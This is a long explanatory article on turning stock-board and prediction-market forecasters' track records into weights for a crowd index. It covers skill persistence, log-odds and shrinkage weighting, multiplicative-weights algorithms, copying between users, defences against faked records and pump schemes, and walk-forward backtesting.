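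They also report that skill persists, but their test compared users' first-year results with their results over the whole sample, which includes the first year. If users had posted evenly over the three and a half years, luck alone would have produced a correlation of about 0.53 between the two. The test is therefore only weak evidence that skilled users stayed skilled.

Kakhbod and colleagues found that users with more followers were less likely to be skilled and more likely to be antiskilled. They counted followers in February 2018, a year after the tweets in their data ended. Users with 1% more tweets had about 0.7% more followers, but users with ten times as many tweets were about 3 percentage points less likely to be skilled.

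Skilled users tended to go against recent price moves, while antiskilled users tended to praise shares that had just risen. A site that gave popular users more weight would therefore favour the wrong people. Skilled users were also no more likely than others to keep posting from 2016 onwards, and an index gains nothing from forecasters' good records once they stop posting.

### Public market forecasters

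Professional commentators have longer records but are no more accurate. For *Guru Grades*, the investment research firm CXO Advisory graded 6,582 public forecasts of the US stock market by 68 experts. The forecasts dated from the end of 1998 to 2012, and 46.9% were right.

The grading was stricter than an up-or-down test. The S&P 500 normally gains about 4% in six months, so a bullish six-month forecast counted as wrong if the index rose by only 1%. The 46.9% therefore doesn't mean that these experts were worse than chance at predicting rises and falls.

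The 68 experts had an average of 97 graded forecasts each. If they all had the same true accuracy of about 47% and each made 97 independent forecasts, the best of them would score around 59% by luck alone. CXO Advisory calls accuracy as high as 70% "quite rare" and warns that some experts' samples are small.

The group's cumulative accuracy declined gradually from 2003 to 2006. CXO Advisory suggests that some experts may have begun with a lucky run, which brought them media attention or gave them the confidence to publish. The firm's grading may also have become stricter. Because early success may be luck, anyone who starts following a forecaster after a famous correct call is likely to be disappointed. The grades cover each expert's whole record, so they don't directly test whether the better experts stayed better.

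### Traders on prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Polymarket, the largest such market, settles trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can follow each account, or wallet, over time, and nobody can delete a bad prediction.

The strongest evidence that skill persists comes from Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2026). Their data cover 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025, according to City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* The researchers compared accounts' profits with those from 10,000 simulations in which chance decided the outcomes. The Jerusalem Post reports that 44% of the accounts they classified as skilled remained skilled in a separate sample, compared with about 10% in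 a parallel test of mutual funds.

Large profits were a much worse guide. Only 12% of the biggest winners beat the simulations, and about 60% of the "lucky winners" became losers on a separate set of events. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) points out that the method needs settled outcomes and final profits, and that it judges an account across all its markets together. An account with inside knowledge of politics could therefore pass without being good at predicting prices.

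Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found less persistence in 588 million Polymarket trades. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, they report that monthly performance was modestly persistent and warn that this may come from sample selection instead of skill.

Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, followed 1,101 wallets chosen for their past success. A wallet's odds of making a profit were 2.63 times as high in the week after a profitable week as in the week after any other. For example, if its chance of a profit was 40% after other weeks, it would be about 64% after a profitable one.

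But some of the "other" weeks had a profit of exactly zero, probably because the wallet was idle, and an idle wallet is unlikely to profit the next week either. With those weeks excluded, the chance that their fuller model ranked a randomly chosen profitable case above an unprofitable one fell from 68% to 58%. Guessing would give 50%.

All of these results concern profits, which have almost nothing to do with hit rates on Polymarket. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* describes Joshua Della Vedova's analysis of 222 million trades, in which retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and still lost money, while automated traders were right about half the time and earned $133 million. A trader who pays an average of 53 cents for contracts that win 51.3% of the time loses an average of 1.7 cents on each, while one who pays 48 cents can profit by being right half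 the time. Persistent profits may therefore reflect a lasting ability to get good prices, which wouldn't help an index.

### Short-term price moves

The Polymarket contracts most like next-day stock calls are bets on whether a cryptocurrency will go up or down over the next few minutes or hours. Trading in them reached about $30–40 million a day by March 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). The persistence studies combine these contracts with others on sports and politics, so they don't show how long accuracy lasts on the cryptocurrency contracts alone. A high hit rate on these contracts could also be misleading, because a trader can be right by manipulating the price that settles the contract.

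Studies of trading in the assets give clearer results. *Public Trader Identity* (2026) scores wallets by how far prices moved in their favour shortly after they traded. Scores for 1–10 July and 11–20 July had a rank correlation of 0.52 among wallets with at least 100 orders in each period, and the persistence was strongest among the top wallets.

*Intraday Forecasting Ability and Liquidity Provision of Institutional Traders* (2026) covers price changes over horizons from one second to 30 minutes. Institutional traders whose buying and selling predicted these changes during a two-day period still predicted them, as a group, during the next three days.

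Some traders can repeatedly anticipate short-term price moves, but they act within seconds or minutes and have little reason to post their predictions on a message board first. Their success is weak evidence that someone who posts "up tomorrow" in the afternoon has a lasting ability to predict the next day's close.

### Why accuracy fades

Most of the drop from 80% to 54% is probably due to luck in the calls used for selection rather than a later loss of skill. Tracking users' hit rates over time after selection is one way to separate the two. The effect of luck disappears immediately, so if luck were the only cause, the hit rate should drop at once and then stay level. If skill is also fading, the hit rate should keep falling. The StockTwits hit rates, 54% soon after selection and about 50% the following year, are weak evidence of a continuing fall because the users were selected in different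 ways.

Even a skilled forecaster can become less accurate when the market changes. For example, a user who predicts a rise after every sharp drop will do badly in a long decline.

Success can also change how a forecaster behaves. Kakhbod and colleagues mention a theory in which influencers build a reputation by sharing valuable information, then stop sharing it once they have a large following.

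Copying mainly hurts the copiers. Jia and Sun made 20 small live purchases to copy successful wallets, and paid more than the original trader in 13 of them. They lost about $3 of the $20 they spent, but 20 trades are too few to show what copiers usually earn. The problem is worse with meme coins (joke cryptocurrencies) on exchanges where every purchase automatically raises the price. In *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026), statistical models picked wallets that went on to make money, but copying those wallets lost money on average.

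Copying can also lower a forecaster's measured hit rate if readers trade before the test's starting price is recorded. Suppose a user's bullish call is normally followed by an average gain of 0.2%, which gives the 54% chance of a rise in the earlier example. If readers see the call and push the price up by 0.15% before the market closes, only 0.05% remains for the next day, and the chance of a rise falls to 51% even though the user knows as much as before. Publishing a list of the best forecasters could speed this up.

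## Turning track records into weights

StockTwits users with good track records seem to be, at best, a few percentage points more accurate than chance on their next prediction. A weighting rule has to give them more weight for that skill without also giving them more weight for past luck.

Most rules count a bullish call as +1 and a bearish call as −1, multiply each by the user's weight, and forecast a rise if the total is positive. When all the weights are positive, this is the same as checking whether the weighted bullishness index is above 0.5. The rules differ in the weight they give a user with hit rate *p*.

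| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Plain count | 1 |
| Proportional | *p*, or the trust coefficient |
| Distance from chance | *p* − ½ |
| Log-odds | log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) |
| Top *k* | 1 for the *k* users with the best records, 0 for everyone else |
| Weighted majority | (1 − η) multiplied by itself once for each wrong call |

If *p* is below ½, the distance and log-odds rules give a negative weight, so a bullish call from that user, an inverse expert, counts in the index as evidence that the price will fall.

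Weighting users in proportion to their hit rates changes very little, because a user who is right 60% of the time gets only 1.2 times the weight of one who is right 50% of the time. In the earlier example of 900 users at 48% and 101 users at 58%, a plain majority was right about 27% of the time, and proportional weights raise that only to about 30%. Log-odds weights raise it to about 98%. This is better than the 95% from the 101 good users alone, because log-odds weights also count each prediction from the other 900 as evidence for the opposite direction. These figures assume that users are independent and that we know their accuracies exactly.

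### Where the log-odds rule comes from

In this example, the odds that the price will rise start out even. A user who is right 60% of the time, on rising and falling days alike, makes a bullish call before 60% of rises and 40% of falls. A bullish call from this user therefore multiplies the odds of a rise by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a bearish call divides them by 1.5.

If users' errors are independent, each call multiplies or divides the odds in the same way:

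odds of a rise = product of *p*/(1 − *p*) over the bulls ÷ product of *p*/(1 − *p*) over the bears

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log of the odds of a rise is the sum of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) over the bulls minus the same sum over the bears, and a rise is more likely than a fall when the result is positive. No other rule based on these calls can be right more often than predicting the more likely direction.

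Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman worked through some small groups in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). In a group of five people with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%, the best member alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7%, and a vote with log-odds weights 92.7%. Under these weights, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

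A user's log-odds weight depends only on that user's accuracy, so it stays the same when others join or leave, but the user's influence can still change a lot. In a group with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the third member's weight is larger than the other two combined, so the best rule is to always follow that member. If the first member improves to 65%, the first two together can outvote the third, and a simple majority becomes the best rule.

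Now compare one user at 60% with two at 55% who disagree with the first:

log(0.60/0.40) = 0.405  2 × log(0.55/0.45) = 0.401

With log-odds weights, the single user narrowly beats the pair. A near-tie is correct, since the single user will be right in about 50.1% of such disagreements. Proportional weights favor the pair by 1.10 to 0.60, while the distance rule gives an exact tie, 0.10 to 0.10. Close to 50%, log-odds are almost exactly four times the distance from chance, and *Towards Group Learning* (2022) notes that multiplying everyone's weight by the same constant doesn't change the result. For next-day stock calls, then, subtracting 50% from the hit rate gives nearly the same result as taking log-odds.

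A user who is right 60% of the time gets twice the weight of one who is right 55% of the time, but adds about four times as much to a crowd's accuracy over many votes, because their votes count for more and are also right more often. It takes about 100 independent users at 55% to match 25 at 60%.

The derivation relies on two assumptions that don't hold on stock boards, even when users are independent. One is that the price is equally likely to rise or fall before any forecasts are counted. If a stock rises on 53% of days, the sum should start at log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12 instead of zero. That is more than half the weight of a user who is right 55% of the time.

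The other is equal accuracy on rising and falling days. For a user who leans one way, the weight of a bullish call should be

log(share of rising days called bullish / share of falling days called bullish).

If a user is right 58% of the time and calls "bullish" on 83% of rising days and 67% of falling days, their bullish calls should get a weight of 0.21, not the 0.32 that the simple formula gives, and their rarer bearish calls should get 0.66. A user who always makes the same call gets log(1/1) = 0. Weighting bullish and bearish calls separately leaves fewer calls for estimating each weight, and someone with 50 calls may have made only a dozen bearish ones.

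### One day, seven users

Seven users make a call on the same stock. Usually 75% of calls on their board are bullish, and over the long run the price has risen on half of days. A and B have made equal numbers of bullish and bearish calls, C always predicts a fall, and the other four are bullish 75% of the time. The shrunken weights use a prior equivalent to 100 calls.

| User | Call today | Right calls | Hit rate | Trust coefficient | Log-odds | Shrunken log-odds | Misses in last 10 days |
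|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bearish | 120 of 200 | 60% | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 2 |
| B | Bearish | 220 of 400 | 55% | 1.47 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 5 |
| C | Bearish | 100 of 200 | 50% | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| D | Bullish | 29 of 50 | 58% | 1.21 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 4 |
| E | Bullish | 28 of 50 | 56% | 1.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 4 |
| F | Bullish | 52 of 100 | 52% | 1.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 5 |
| G | Bullish | 22 of 50 | 44% | 0.84 | −0.24 | −0.08 | 6 |

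The forecast depends on the rule.

| Rule | Weight for a rise | Weight for a fall | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 4 | 3 | Rise |
| Hit rate | 2.10 | 1.65 | Rise |
| Trust coefficient | 4.27 | 5.07 | Fall |
| Best user only | 0 | 1 | Fall |
| Best three, equal votes | 2 | 1 | Rise |
| Log-odds, ignoring G | 0.64 | 0.61 | Rise |
| Log-odds, reversing G | 0.64 | 0.85 | Fall |
| Shrunken log-odds, reversing G | 0.23 | 0.51 | Fall |
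| Weighted majority, 10% penalty | 2.43 | 1.88 | Rise |
| Weighted majority, 50% penalty | 0.17 | 0.29 | Fall |

Trust coefficients and the log-odds rule can both forecast a fall, but for different reasons. C has the highest trust coefficient because bearish calls earn a lot of credit on a bullish board, and without C the trust coefficients would forecast a rise. The log-odds rule gives C no weight.

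The top-*k* rule is sensitive to *k*. The best user alone points to a fall, the best two are tied, the best three point to a rise, the best four are tied again, and the best five point to a rise. A researcher can't tell from these seven users' records which *k* is right, and so has to choose it using other data.

With unshrunken log-odds, the forecast depends on G, whose 22 right calls out of 50 could easily be bad luck. Shrinkage cuts the weights of D and E by about two-thirds, because they have only 50 calls each, and the forecast is then bearish with or without G. It is only weakly bearish, though, with a 43% chance of a rise. The plain count isn't strongly bullish either, because an index of 0.57 is low for a board that is usually at 0.75.

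### When the measured accuracies are wrong

A user with nine right calls out of ten has a log-odds weight of log 9, or 2.2, as much as eleven users with 55% hit rates combined. A user with one right call out of one has an infinite weight and decides every forecast. Log-odds weighting works badly on a stock board because the weight rises fastest as the hit rate nears 100%, and almost all hit rates that high come from very short records.

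Shrinking the hit rate before taking the logarithm solves this. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, prove that if users' true accuracies follow a known beta distribution, the best possible weight is

log((α + right calls) / (β + wrong calls)),

where α and β are the numbers of imaginary right and wrong calls in the prior. With 50 of each, nine out of ten gives log(59/51) = 0.15, which is less than the weight of a proven 55% user. They also show that without an assumption about how accuracies vary, no rule is best for every possible crowd.

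The simulations used five forecasters and 100,000 trials. One test used the true accuracies that made the difference between log-odds and *p* − ½ as large as possible. Even so, the *p* − ½ weights did better until each forecaster had about 13 past calls. In a second test, each accuracy was drawn at random from 0% to 100%, and log-odds based on raw hit rates needed about 60 past calls to overtake *p* − ½. The shrunken weights did best throughout this second test.

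Those forecasters were easy to tell apart. On a stock board, the more practical worry is that weights estimated from track records will do worse than equal weights. Suppose 101 independent users have true hit rates that average 52%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A normal approximation gives the following accuracy for the whole group.

| Past calls per user | Equal weights | Measured hit rate − 50% | Shrunken hit rate − 50% | True hit rates known |
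|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66% | 59% | 67% | 77% |
| 200 | 66% | 70% | 71% | 77% |

When each user has 20 past calls, weighting by measured hit rates loses almost half of the crowd's advantage over a coin toss. The rule gives large positive weights to lucky users and reverses the calls of unlucky ones, many of whom are better than chance. Measured weights do better than equal weights only when users have more than about 85 past calls each, and the median StockTwits user in Kakhbod and colleagues' data had probably made about 12. Shrunken weights avoid the loss because they move towards equal weights when records are short.

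Negative weights are especially prone to this kind of error. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds from Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Du, 2019) tested a method that reverses the calls of StockTwits users with bad records. Users needed only ten predictions to be included, and about half of these users had been right less than 50% of the time, so the method could reverse the calls of a large part of the crowd. On a 100-point scale for next-day forecasts, the full method scored 84.1, compared with 69.2 for a version that dropped users with negative weights.

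This result supports using inverse experts less strongly than it seems to, because a constant forecast of 50/50 would have scored 75 on this scale. Reversing some of a bullish crowd's calls tends to move an overconfident index towards the middle, which alone could account for nearly 6 of the 15 points. The test also used cross-validation, which can set weights using calls made after the day of the forecast. On Good Judgment Open, a site where people forecast world events, only about 7% of users had been right less than half the time, and reversing their forecasts made no significant difference. More direct evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose worst users in 2022 were back near 50% in 2023. An index should probably set negative weights to zero unless the records behind them are very long.

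### Updating weights after each outcome

Computer scientists have a different approach, which makes no assumptions about accuracy at all. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, start everyone with a weight of 1, follow the side with more weight, and multiply the weight of users who were wrong by a fixed factor below 1. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, explain the method with daily calls on a single stock. The callers may be copying one another and may know nothing. Even so, the method's number of mistakes *M* has a limit:

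M ≤ 2(1 + η) · m + 2 · ln(n) / η

Here *n* is the number of users, *m* is the number of mistakes by the best of them, and η is the penalty, at most one half. Whenever the method is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most 1 − η/2 times its previous value. The total starts at *n* and can never be less than the best user's weight, which is (1 − η)ᵐ. Together, these limits cap the number of mistakes the method can make.

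The factor of 2 weakens the bound considerably. If the best of 1,000 users is right on 60% of 250 trading days, that user makes 100 mistakes, and the bound on the method's mistakes is about 305, more than the number of days. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) notes that no method with a fixed response can remove the factor, because the price could always move opposite to the method's forecast. If one user always says "up" and another always says "down", the method would then be wrong every day, although one of the two users would be right at least half the time.

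Randomizing the forecast removes the factor. If 75% of the weight is bullish, the method forecasts a rise with 75% probability. The expected number of mistakes is at most (1 + η) · *m* + ln(*n*)/η. Publishing the 75% itself suits an index, and Littlestone and Warmuth show that it works just as well if we score forecasts by their distance from the outcome.

Regret is the difference between the number of mistakes the method makes and the number made by the best user in hindsight. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) gives the best achievable bound on regret, which grows in proportion to √(*T* log *n*) for *n* users over *T* days. The average regret per day therefore shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the method does almost as well as the best user.

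The randomized method isn't guaranteed to beat chance. In the example with 1,000 users and 250 days, its bound is about 153 mistakes, while tossing a coin would give about 125. The bound falls below the coin's error rate only after about 1,100 trading days if the best user is right 60% of the time, and after nearly 5,000 days, or 20 years, if that user is right 55% of the time. The method may do much better than its bound, but if all 1,000 users toss coins, it will be right on only about half of the 250 days, even though the best user will turn out to have been right on about 60%.

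Doing nearly as well as the best user is also a modest aim when pooling could beat every user. Suppose two users call every day, one right 60% of the time and the other 55%. Log-odds weights stay at 2 to 1 however long the records become. Weighted majority with a 10% penalty per mistake gives the better user nearly 4 times the other's weight after 250 days and almost 200 times after 1,000, so it eventually follows one person.

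That concentration makes the method slow to react if the better user becomes less accurate. After 1,000 days, the other user would have to make 50 fewer mistakes to reach the same weight. Littlestone and Warmuth describe a version that keeps every weight above a floor, and they prove a bound for sequences in which the best forecaster changes several times. A floor at a tenth of the leader's weight would reduce the 50 mistakes to about 22. The exponential averaging described earlier also lets users regain weight, and a researcher can convert the averaged hit rate to a log-odds weight each morning.

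Weighted majority also needs a change for message boards, because it assumes that everyone makes a call every day. Users lose weight only for wrong calls, so anyone who stays silent keeps theirs. After 250 days, a user with three wrong calls and no right ones would have far more weight than a daily caller who was right 60% of the time. One remedy is to multiply a silent user's weight each day by the average factor applied to the users who posted.

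### Users who copy one another

The regret bound holds no matter how much users copy one another, but the log-odds rule requires them to be independent. Suppose ten users repeat the same newsletter, which is right 55% of the time, and one independent user is right 65% of the time. If the rule treats the ten as separate voters, their combined weight is 2.01 against 0.62, so they win every disagreement with the independent user. In those disagreements, the rule would put their chance of being right at about 80%, but the true figure is about 40%.

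Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting voters into blocs so that voters may depend on others in their own bloc but not on anyone outside it. We then find the best rule for combining votes within each bloc, measure the accuracy of the combined vote, and give the bloc a single log-odds weight. The newsletter's ten readers would share a weight of 0.20, and the independent user would outvote them. Shapley and Grofman expect the method to work well even if blocs are slightly correlated.

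A rough way to discount users who partly copy each other is to multiply each user's weight by the effective number of independent users divided by the actual number. Ten users whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.7 independent users, so each would keep 27% of their usual weight.

Finding the blocs is harder than weighting them. A correlation over 50 shared days has a standard error of about 0.14. A group of 1,000 users has almost 500,000 pairs, and several hundred of those would show correlations above 0.4 by chance. Shared links, replies and near-identical wording are useful extra evidence, but they don't identify people who read the same news privately.

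*CrowdIQ* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2017) discounts later calls, so it doesn't need to find blocs. It ranks the day's calls in each direction by time and gives each call about 95% of the weight of the one before it. The tenth bullish call counts 64% as much as the first, and the fiftieth 9%. In Du's later test, removing a similar discount lowered the next-day score from 84.1 to 81.5.

The discount limits the calls in one direction to a total of about 20.5 full votes, however many people post, so the index can understate a majority on busy boards. If all users have equal weight, 30 bulls and 10 bears give an index of 0.66, and 300 bulls and 100 bears give 0.50. Without the discount, both would give 0.75. The method also treats everyone who posts late as a copier, including someone who waited to read the company's results. The researchers chose the rate of discounting arbitrarily.

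There is good evidence that people who forecast prices pay attention to one another. In *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions*, Adjodah, Leng and colleagues (2021) asked 2,037 mid-career finance professionals to predict the S&P 500 or the price of gold or oil at the end of a three-week round. After making a first estimate, participants saw a chart of other people's predictions and six months of price history, then made a second estimate. Models based on the other predictions explained the revisions better than models based on the price history.

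Across the rounds, groups of predictions that relied more on other people's estimates were less accurate on average but more consistent. In the last week before Britain's vote to leave the European Union, however, predictions that relied on price history became much worse, while those that relied on other people's estimates did not. That comparison uses 52 pairs of predictions from one unusual week. Every participant also saw both kinds of information, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of either.

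*Measuring User Influence in Financial Microblogs* (Cortez, Oliveira and Ferreira, 2016) ranked StockTwits users by how often others shared or answered their posts. In several of the rankings, the daily mood of the most influential users correlated with everyone else's at more than 0.6. Followers may have been copying leaders, or both groups may have been reacting to the same price. Either way, giving influential users extra weight would mostly repeat what the crowd was already saying.

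*Cunning of the Bulls?* (2026), the largest study of discussion networks, supports looking for variety. It analysed about 160 million StockTwits posts from nearly a decade and found that predictions were more accurate for stocks whose crowds "bridged" different parts of the site's discussion network, and for stocks whose discussion was more diverse in content. The two effects were largely independent, so the range of groups in a crowd doesn't reliably indicate how varied its discussion is.

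This suggests spreading an index's weight across groups of users who don't normally talk to one another. But the study compared crowds and did not test weighting rules. Its evidence is also observational, so stocks that attract a broad crowd may be easier to predict for other reasons. Even so, agreement between separate groups is a better sign than the same number of votes from one group.

### Gaming the weights

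Giving more weight to accounts with accurate records gives people a reason to fake those records. A simple way to do this is to open 1,024 accounts and have half predict a rise and half a fall, then each day split the accounts that have been right so far in the same way. After ten days, one account will have ten correct predictions out of ten, without any forecasting skill on the operator's part.

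Shrinkage removes most of the benefit of this trick, since an account with ten right calls out of ten gets a weight of only 0.18 when the prior is worth 100 calls. An operator can gain more influence by running many accounts for longer. If 1,000 accounts make random calls for 100 days, about 28 of them will have at least 60 right, and each will have a shrunken weight of at least 0.20. When all 28 make the same call on the same day, their combined weight is at least 5.6, compared with 0.27 for an honest user with 120 right calls out of 200. Reversing the calls of bad accounts doesn't prevent this, because the operator stops posting from the losing accounts.

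A manipulator can also use an account that has already earned a high weight. Suppose the account's owner buys a thinly traded share, posts a bullish call shortly before the market closes at 1.00, and sells the next day to readers who have pushed the price up to 1.10. A week later the share is at 0.90. The call was right at a one-day horizon, so the manipulation increases the account's weight. Du points out that StockTwits users may have reasons to mislead others, while people forecasting events on Good Judgment Open usually have no personal stake in the outcome.

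A widely followed index would add to the problem, because a heavily weighted account could move the index and, through it, the price. Arora and colleagues note that the regret bound still holds when outcomes depend on the current weights. But the bound only compares the index with its best user, who in this case might be the manipulator.

**Caps** limit how much of a stock's total weight one account can have on one day. A 5% cap stops a single trusted account from determining the forecast, but 28 accounts used together can still do so. Caps also reduce accuracy when one user is much better than the others. In Shapley and Grofman's group with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, giving each member an equal vote lowers the group's accuracy from 70% to about 67%. A tighter cap for stocks on which a user has little history would stop someone from building a record on Apple and using it to sway the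 forecast for a tiny company. It would also limit the influence of some good forecasters on stocks that attract few calls.

Delays slow manipulation. An index can ignore an account until it has, say, 100 scored calls on at least 60 different days, and wait a week before a new result changes anyone's weight. Scoring calls on small stocks after both one day and five would catch the share that rose from 1.00 to 1.10 and then fell to 0.90. Keeping the weights secret makes it harder to know which accounts are worth buying. These measures don't stop someone willing to wait, and the calls can't be delayed, since a next-day forecast is useless by the following evening.

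**Account checks** can limit how many accounts a manipulator can use. A site can require a phone number or a payment, and can look for accounts that share a device or an internet address. Outside researchers see only posts and times, so they have to look for similar wording, matching schedules, or groups of new accounts whose calls are suspiciously well balanced between rises and falls. They also need an archive that keeps closed accounts, because the accounts that made the losing calls are the clearest evidence of the scheme. A sudden change in an account's language, posting hours or choice of stocks may mean that it has a new owner. But identity checks won't catch real people who agree in a private chat to post the same call, and their accounts may have years of honest records.

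## Testing a weighted index against a plain count

A weighting scheme with shrinkage, decay and caps has many settings, and a researcher who tries enough of them will find some that would have beaten the plain count in the past. A walk-forward test is a fairer check, because each day's forecast uses weights calculated only from outcomes already known at the time.

### The procedure

1. Fix the scoring rules in advance: what counts as a call, which two prices settle it, what happens on flat days, and what index value means "rise".
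2. On the first test day, calculate every user's weight from calls whose results are already known.
3. Combine that day's calls into a weighted index and a plain count, and record both forecasts.
4. When the result arrives, mark both forecasts right or wrong, update the users' records and move on a day.
5. Choose all the settings on earlier data, then run the finished method once on a final period that nobody has used.

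*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) distinguishes an expanding window, which keeps all past data, from a rolling window, which works like the fixed window of recent calls described earlier.

Hill and Ready-Campbell learned their settings on picks from August to December 2007, adjusted them on picks from January to May 2008, and tested them on the rest of 2008. They considered that test far too short and wrote that a strategy should ideally be tested over five or ten years.

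The final period is a fair test only the first time it is used. If a researcher tries 20 unrelated versions of the index on it, none of them truly better than the plain count, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly better at the 5% level. *Bitcoin Price Prediction* (2026), a review of forecasting research, therefore recommends reporting how many versions the researchers tried.

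### Using a price that isn't known yet

Suppose a researcher collects posts until 15:55 each day and scores each call on the change from that day's close to the next. At 15:55 on Wednesday 4 March 2026, the program has to forecast Thursday's close.

| Call made on | Closes that settle it | Result known | Usable at 15:55 on 4 March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | 2 and 3 March | 3 March, 16:00 | Yes |
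| Tuesday 3 March | 3 and 4 March | 4 March, 16:00 | No |
| Wednesday 4 March | 4 and 5 March | 5 March, 16:00 | No |

A finished dataset already contains all three results, so a program that uses "all calls before 4 March" will include Tuesday's calls. Suppose the share closed at 50.00 on Tuesday, stood at 49.95 at 15:55 on Wednesday, and closed at 50.05 that day. The program credits Tuesday's bulls with a correct call, although they looked wrong at 15:55.

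Using a result five minutes early probably does little harm, but the problem grows with the horizon. With a five-day horizon, the close on 10 March settles the call made on Tuesday, 3 March. A program that uses this result on 4 March has information from four of the five days it is trying to forecast. The latest call it could properly use is from 24 February.

Including today's call in a user's record is worse still. Suppose a program selects users who were right on at least 16 of their last 20 calls, and today's call is one of the 20. Users who guess by tossing a coin and still pass will have been right on 81% of those calls on average, so they will also seem to be right on 81% of today's. Zhou and colleagues' printed algorithm takes a user's 20 most recent posts and checks the next day's price change for each, with no step that removes posts still awaiting a result. Their program may well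 remove them, but we can't tell from the printed algorithm.

Training on earlier data and testing on later data doesn't prevent these mistakes. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept that order but broke one timing rule at a time in trading strategies for American and Chinese shares. They measured how each change affected the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above a safe investment's, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return.

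With correct timing, a simple linear model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.68 on American shares. When the model used a day's high, low and close to trade at that day's opening price, the ratio rose by 21.65, to a level no real strategy could reach. Trading at the same close that produced the signal, which resembles the five-minute error, lowered the original ratio by only 0.03.

One of their checks is easy to adapt. The researcher replaces every price after the forecast time with random numbers and runs the program again. If that day's weights change, the program is using future prices.

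The average hit rate used for shrinkage, the strength of the prior and each stock's base rate must also come from past data. The list of users must too, because including only people who were still posting at the end of the dataset uses information that wasn't available at the start.

### What to compare it with

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Plain count of the same posts | The posts were informative however one weighted them |
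| Always predicting the commoner direction | The price mostly moved one way, and so did the forecasts |
| Past prices alone | Users repeated what recent price moves already showed |
| The same weights, shuffled among users | Any set of unequal weights would have done as well |

A weighted index could beat a plain count just by removing the board's bullish lean. For a fair comparison, the researcher should also test a plain count that predicts a rise only when it is above its usual level on earlier days.

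Always predicting the more common direction can be hard to beat. Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, tested forecasts for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 over 800 trading days ending in March 2024. Always predicting a rise was right 52.57% of the time, compared with 50.25% for repeating the previous day's direction and 49.94% for guessing at random.

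The simplest rules based on past prices predict that yesterday's direction will repeat or reverse. A stricter test fits a model to the last few days' returns, then checks whether adding the weighted index improves the forecasts. If users turn bullish after sharp falls, and prices tend to recover then, the index will look informative even though past prices contain the same information.

The researcher shuffles the weights by giving each user another user's whole series of daily weights, then reruns the test, repeating both steps perhaps 1,000 times. If 30 of the shuffled indices do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is 31/1,001, or about 3%. Hill and Ready-Campbell ran two similar checks, choosing their "experts" at random and reassigning picks to random users. Both versions did badly, which is good evidence that their rankings contained some information.

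Shuffling the weights can still mislead if the highest weights belong to bears and the price falls during the test. The shuffled versions give some of those weights to bulls, so the real index beats most of them even if nobody has any skill. Swapping weights only between users with a similar number of calls and a similar share of bullish calls largely avoids this.

Researchers can also shuffle dates to test whether an index's timing matters. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) describes a check that moves each company's news signals to random trading days. On a message board, this would preserve the usual mood of posts about each stock but scramble its timing. If an index did just as well after the shuffle, it would have identified only which stocks rose over the whole period.

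### How many days a test needs

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the American standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of independent trials needed to tell a true rate *p₁* from a reference rate *p₀*. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, it is

N = [(1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

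| True hit rate | Independent days needed to tell it from 50% | Years of trading |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 | less than 1 |
| 55% | about 780 | 3 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | 20 |

The two indices often make the same forecast. On those days both are right or both are wrong, so only the days when they disagree can show which is better. McNemar's test counts how often each index was right on those days and calculates how likely a fair coin would be to produce a split at least as uneven.

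Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, who were planning a trial of eye surgery for children, give the relationship between disagreements and overall accuracy:

accuracy gap = disagreement rate × (2 × share of disagreements won − 1).

If a weighted index and a plain count disagree on one day in ten, and the weighted index is right on 55% of those days, its overall accuracy is only one percentage point higher. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 780 disagreements, which would take about 7,800 trading days, or 31 years, to collect.

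| Days with disagreement | Disagreements won by the weighted index | Accuracy gap | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 1 point | about 7,800 |
| 10% | 60% | 2 points | about 1,900 |
| 30% | 55% | 3 points | about 2,600 |
| 2% | 75% | 1 point | about 1,400 |

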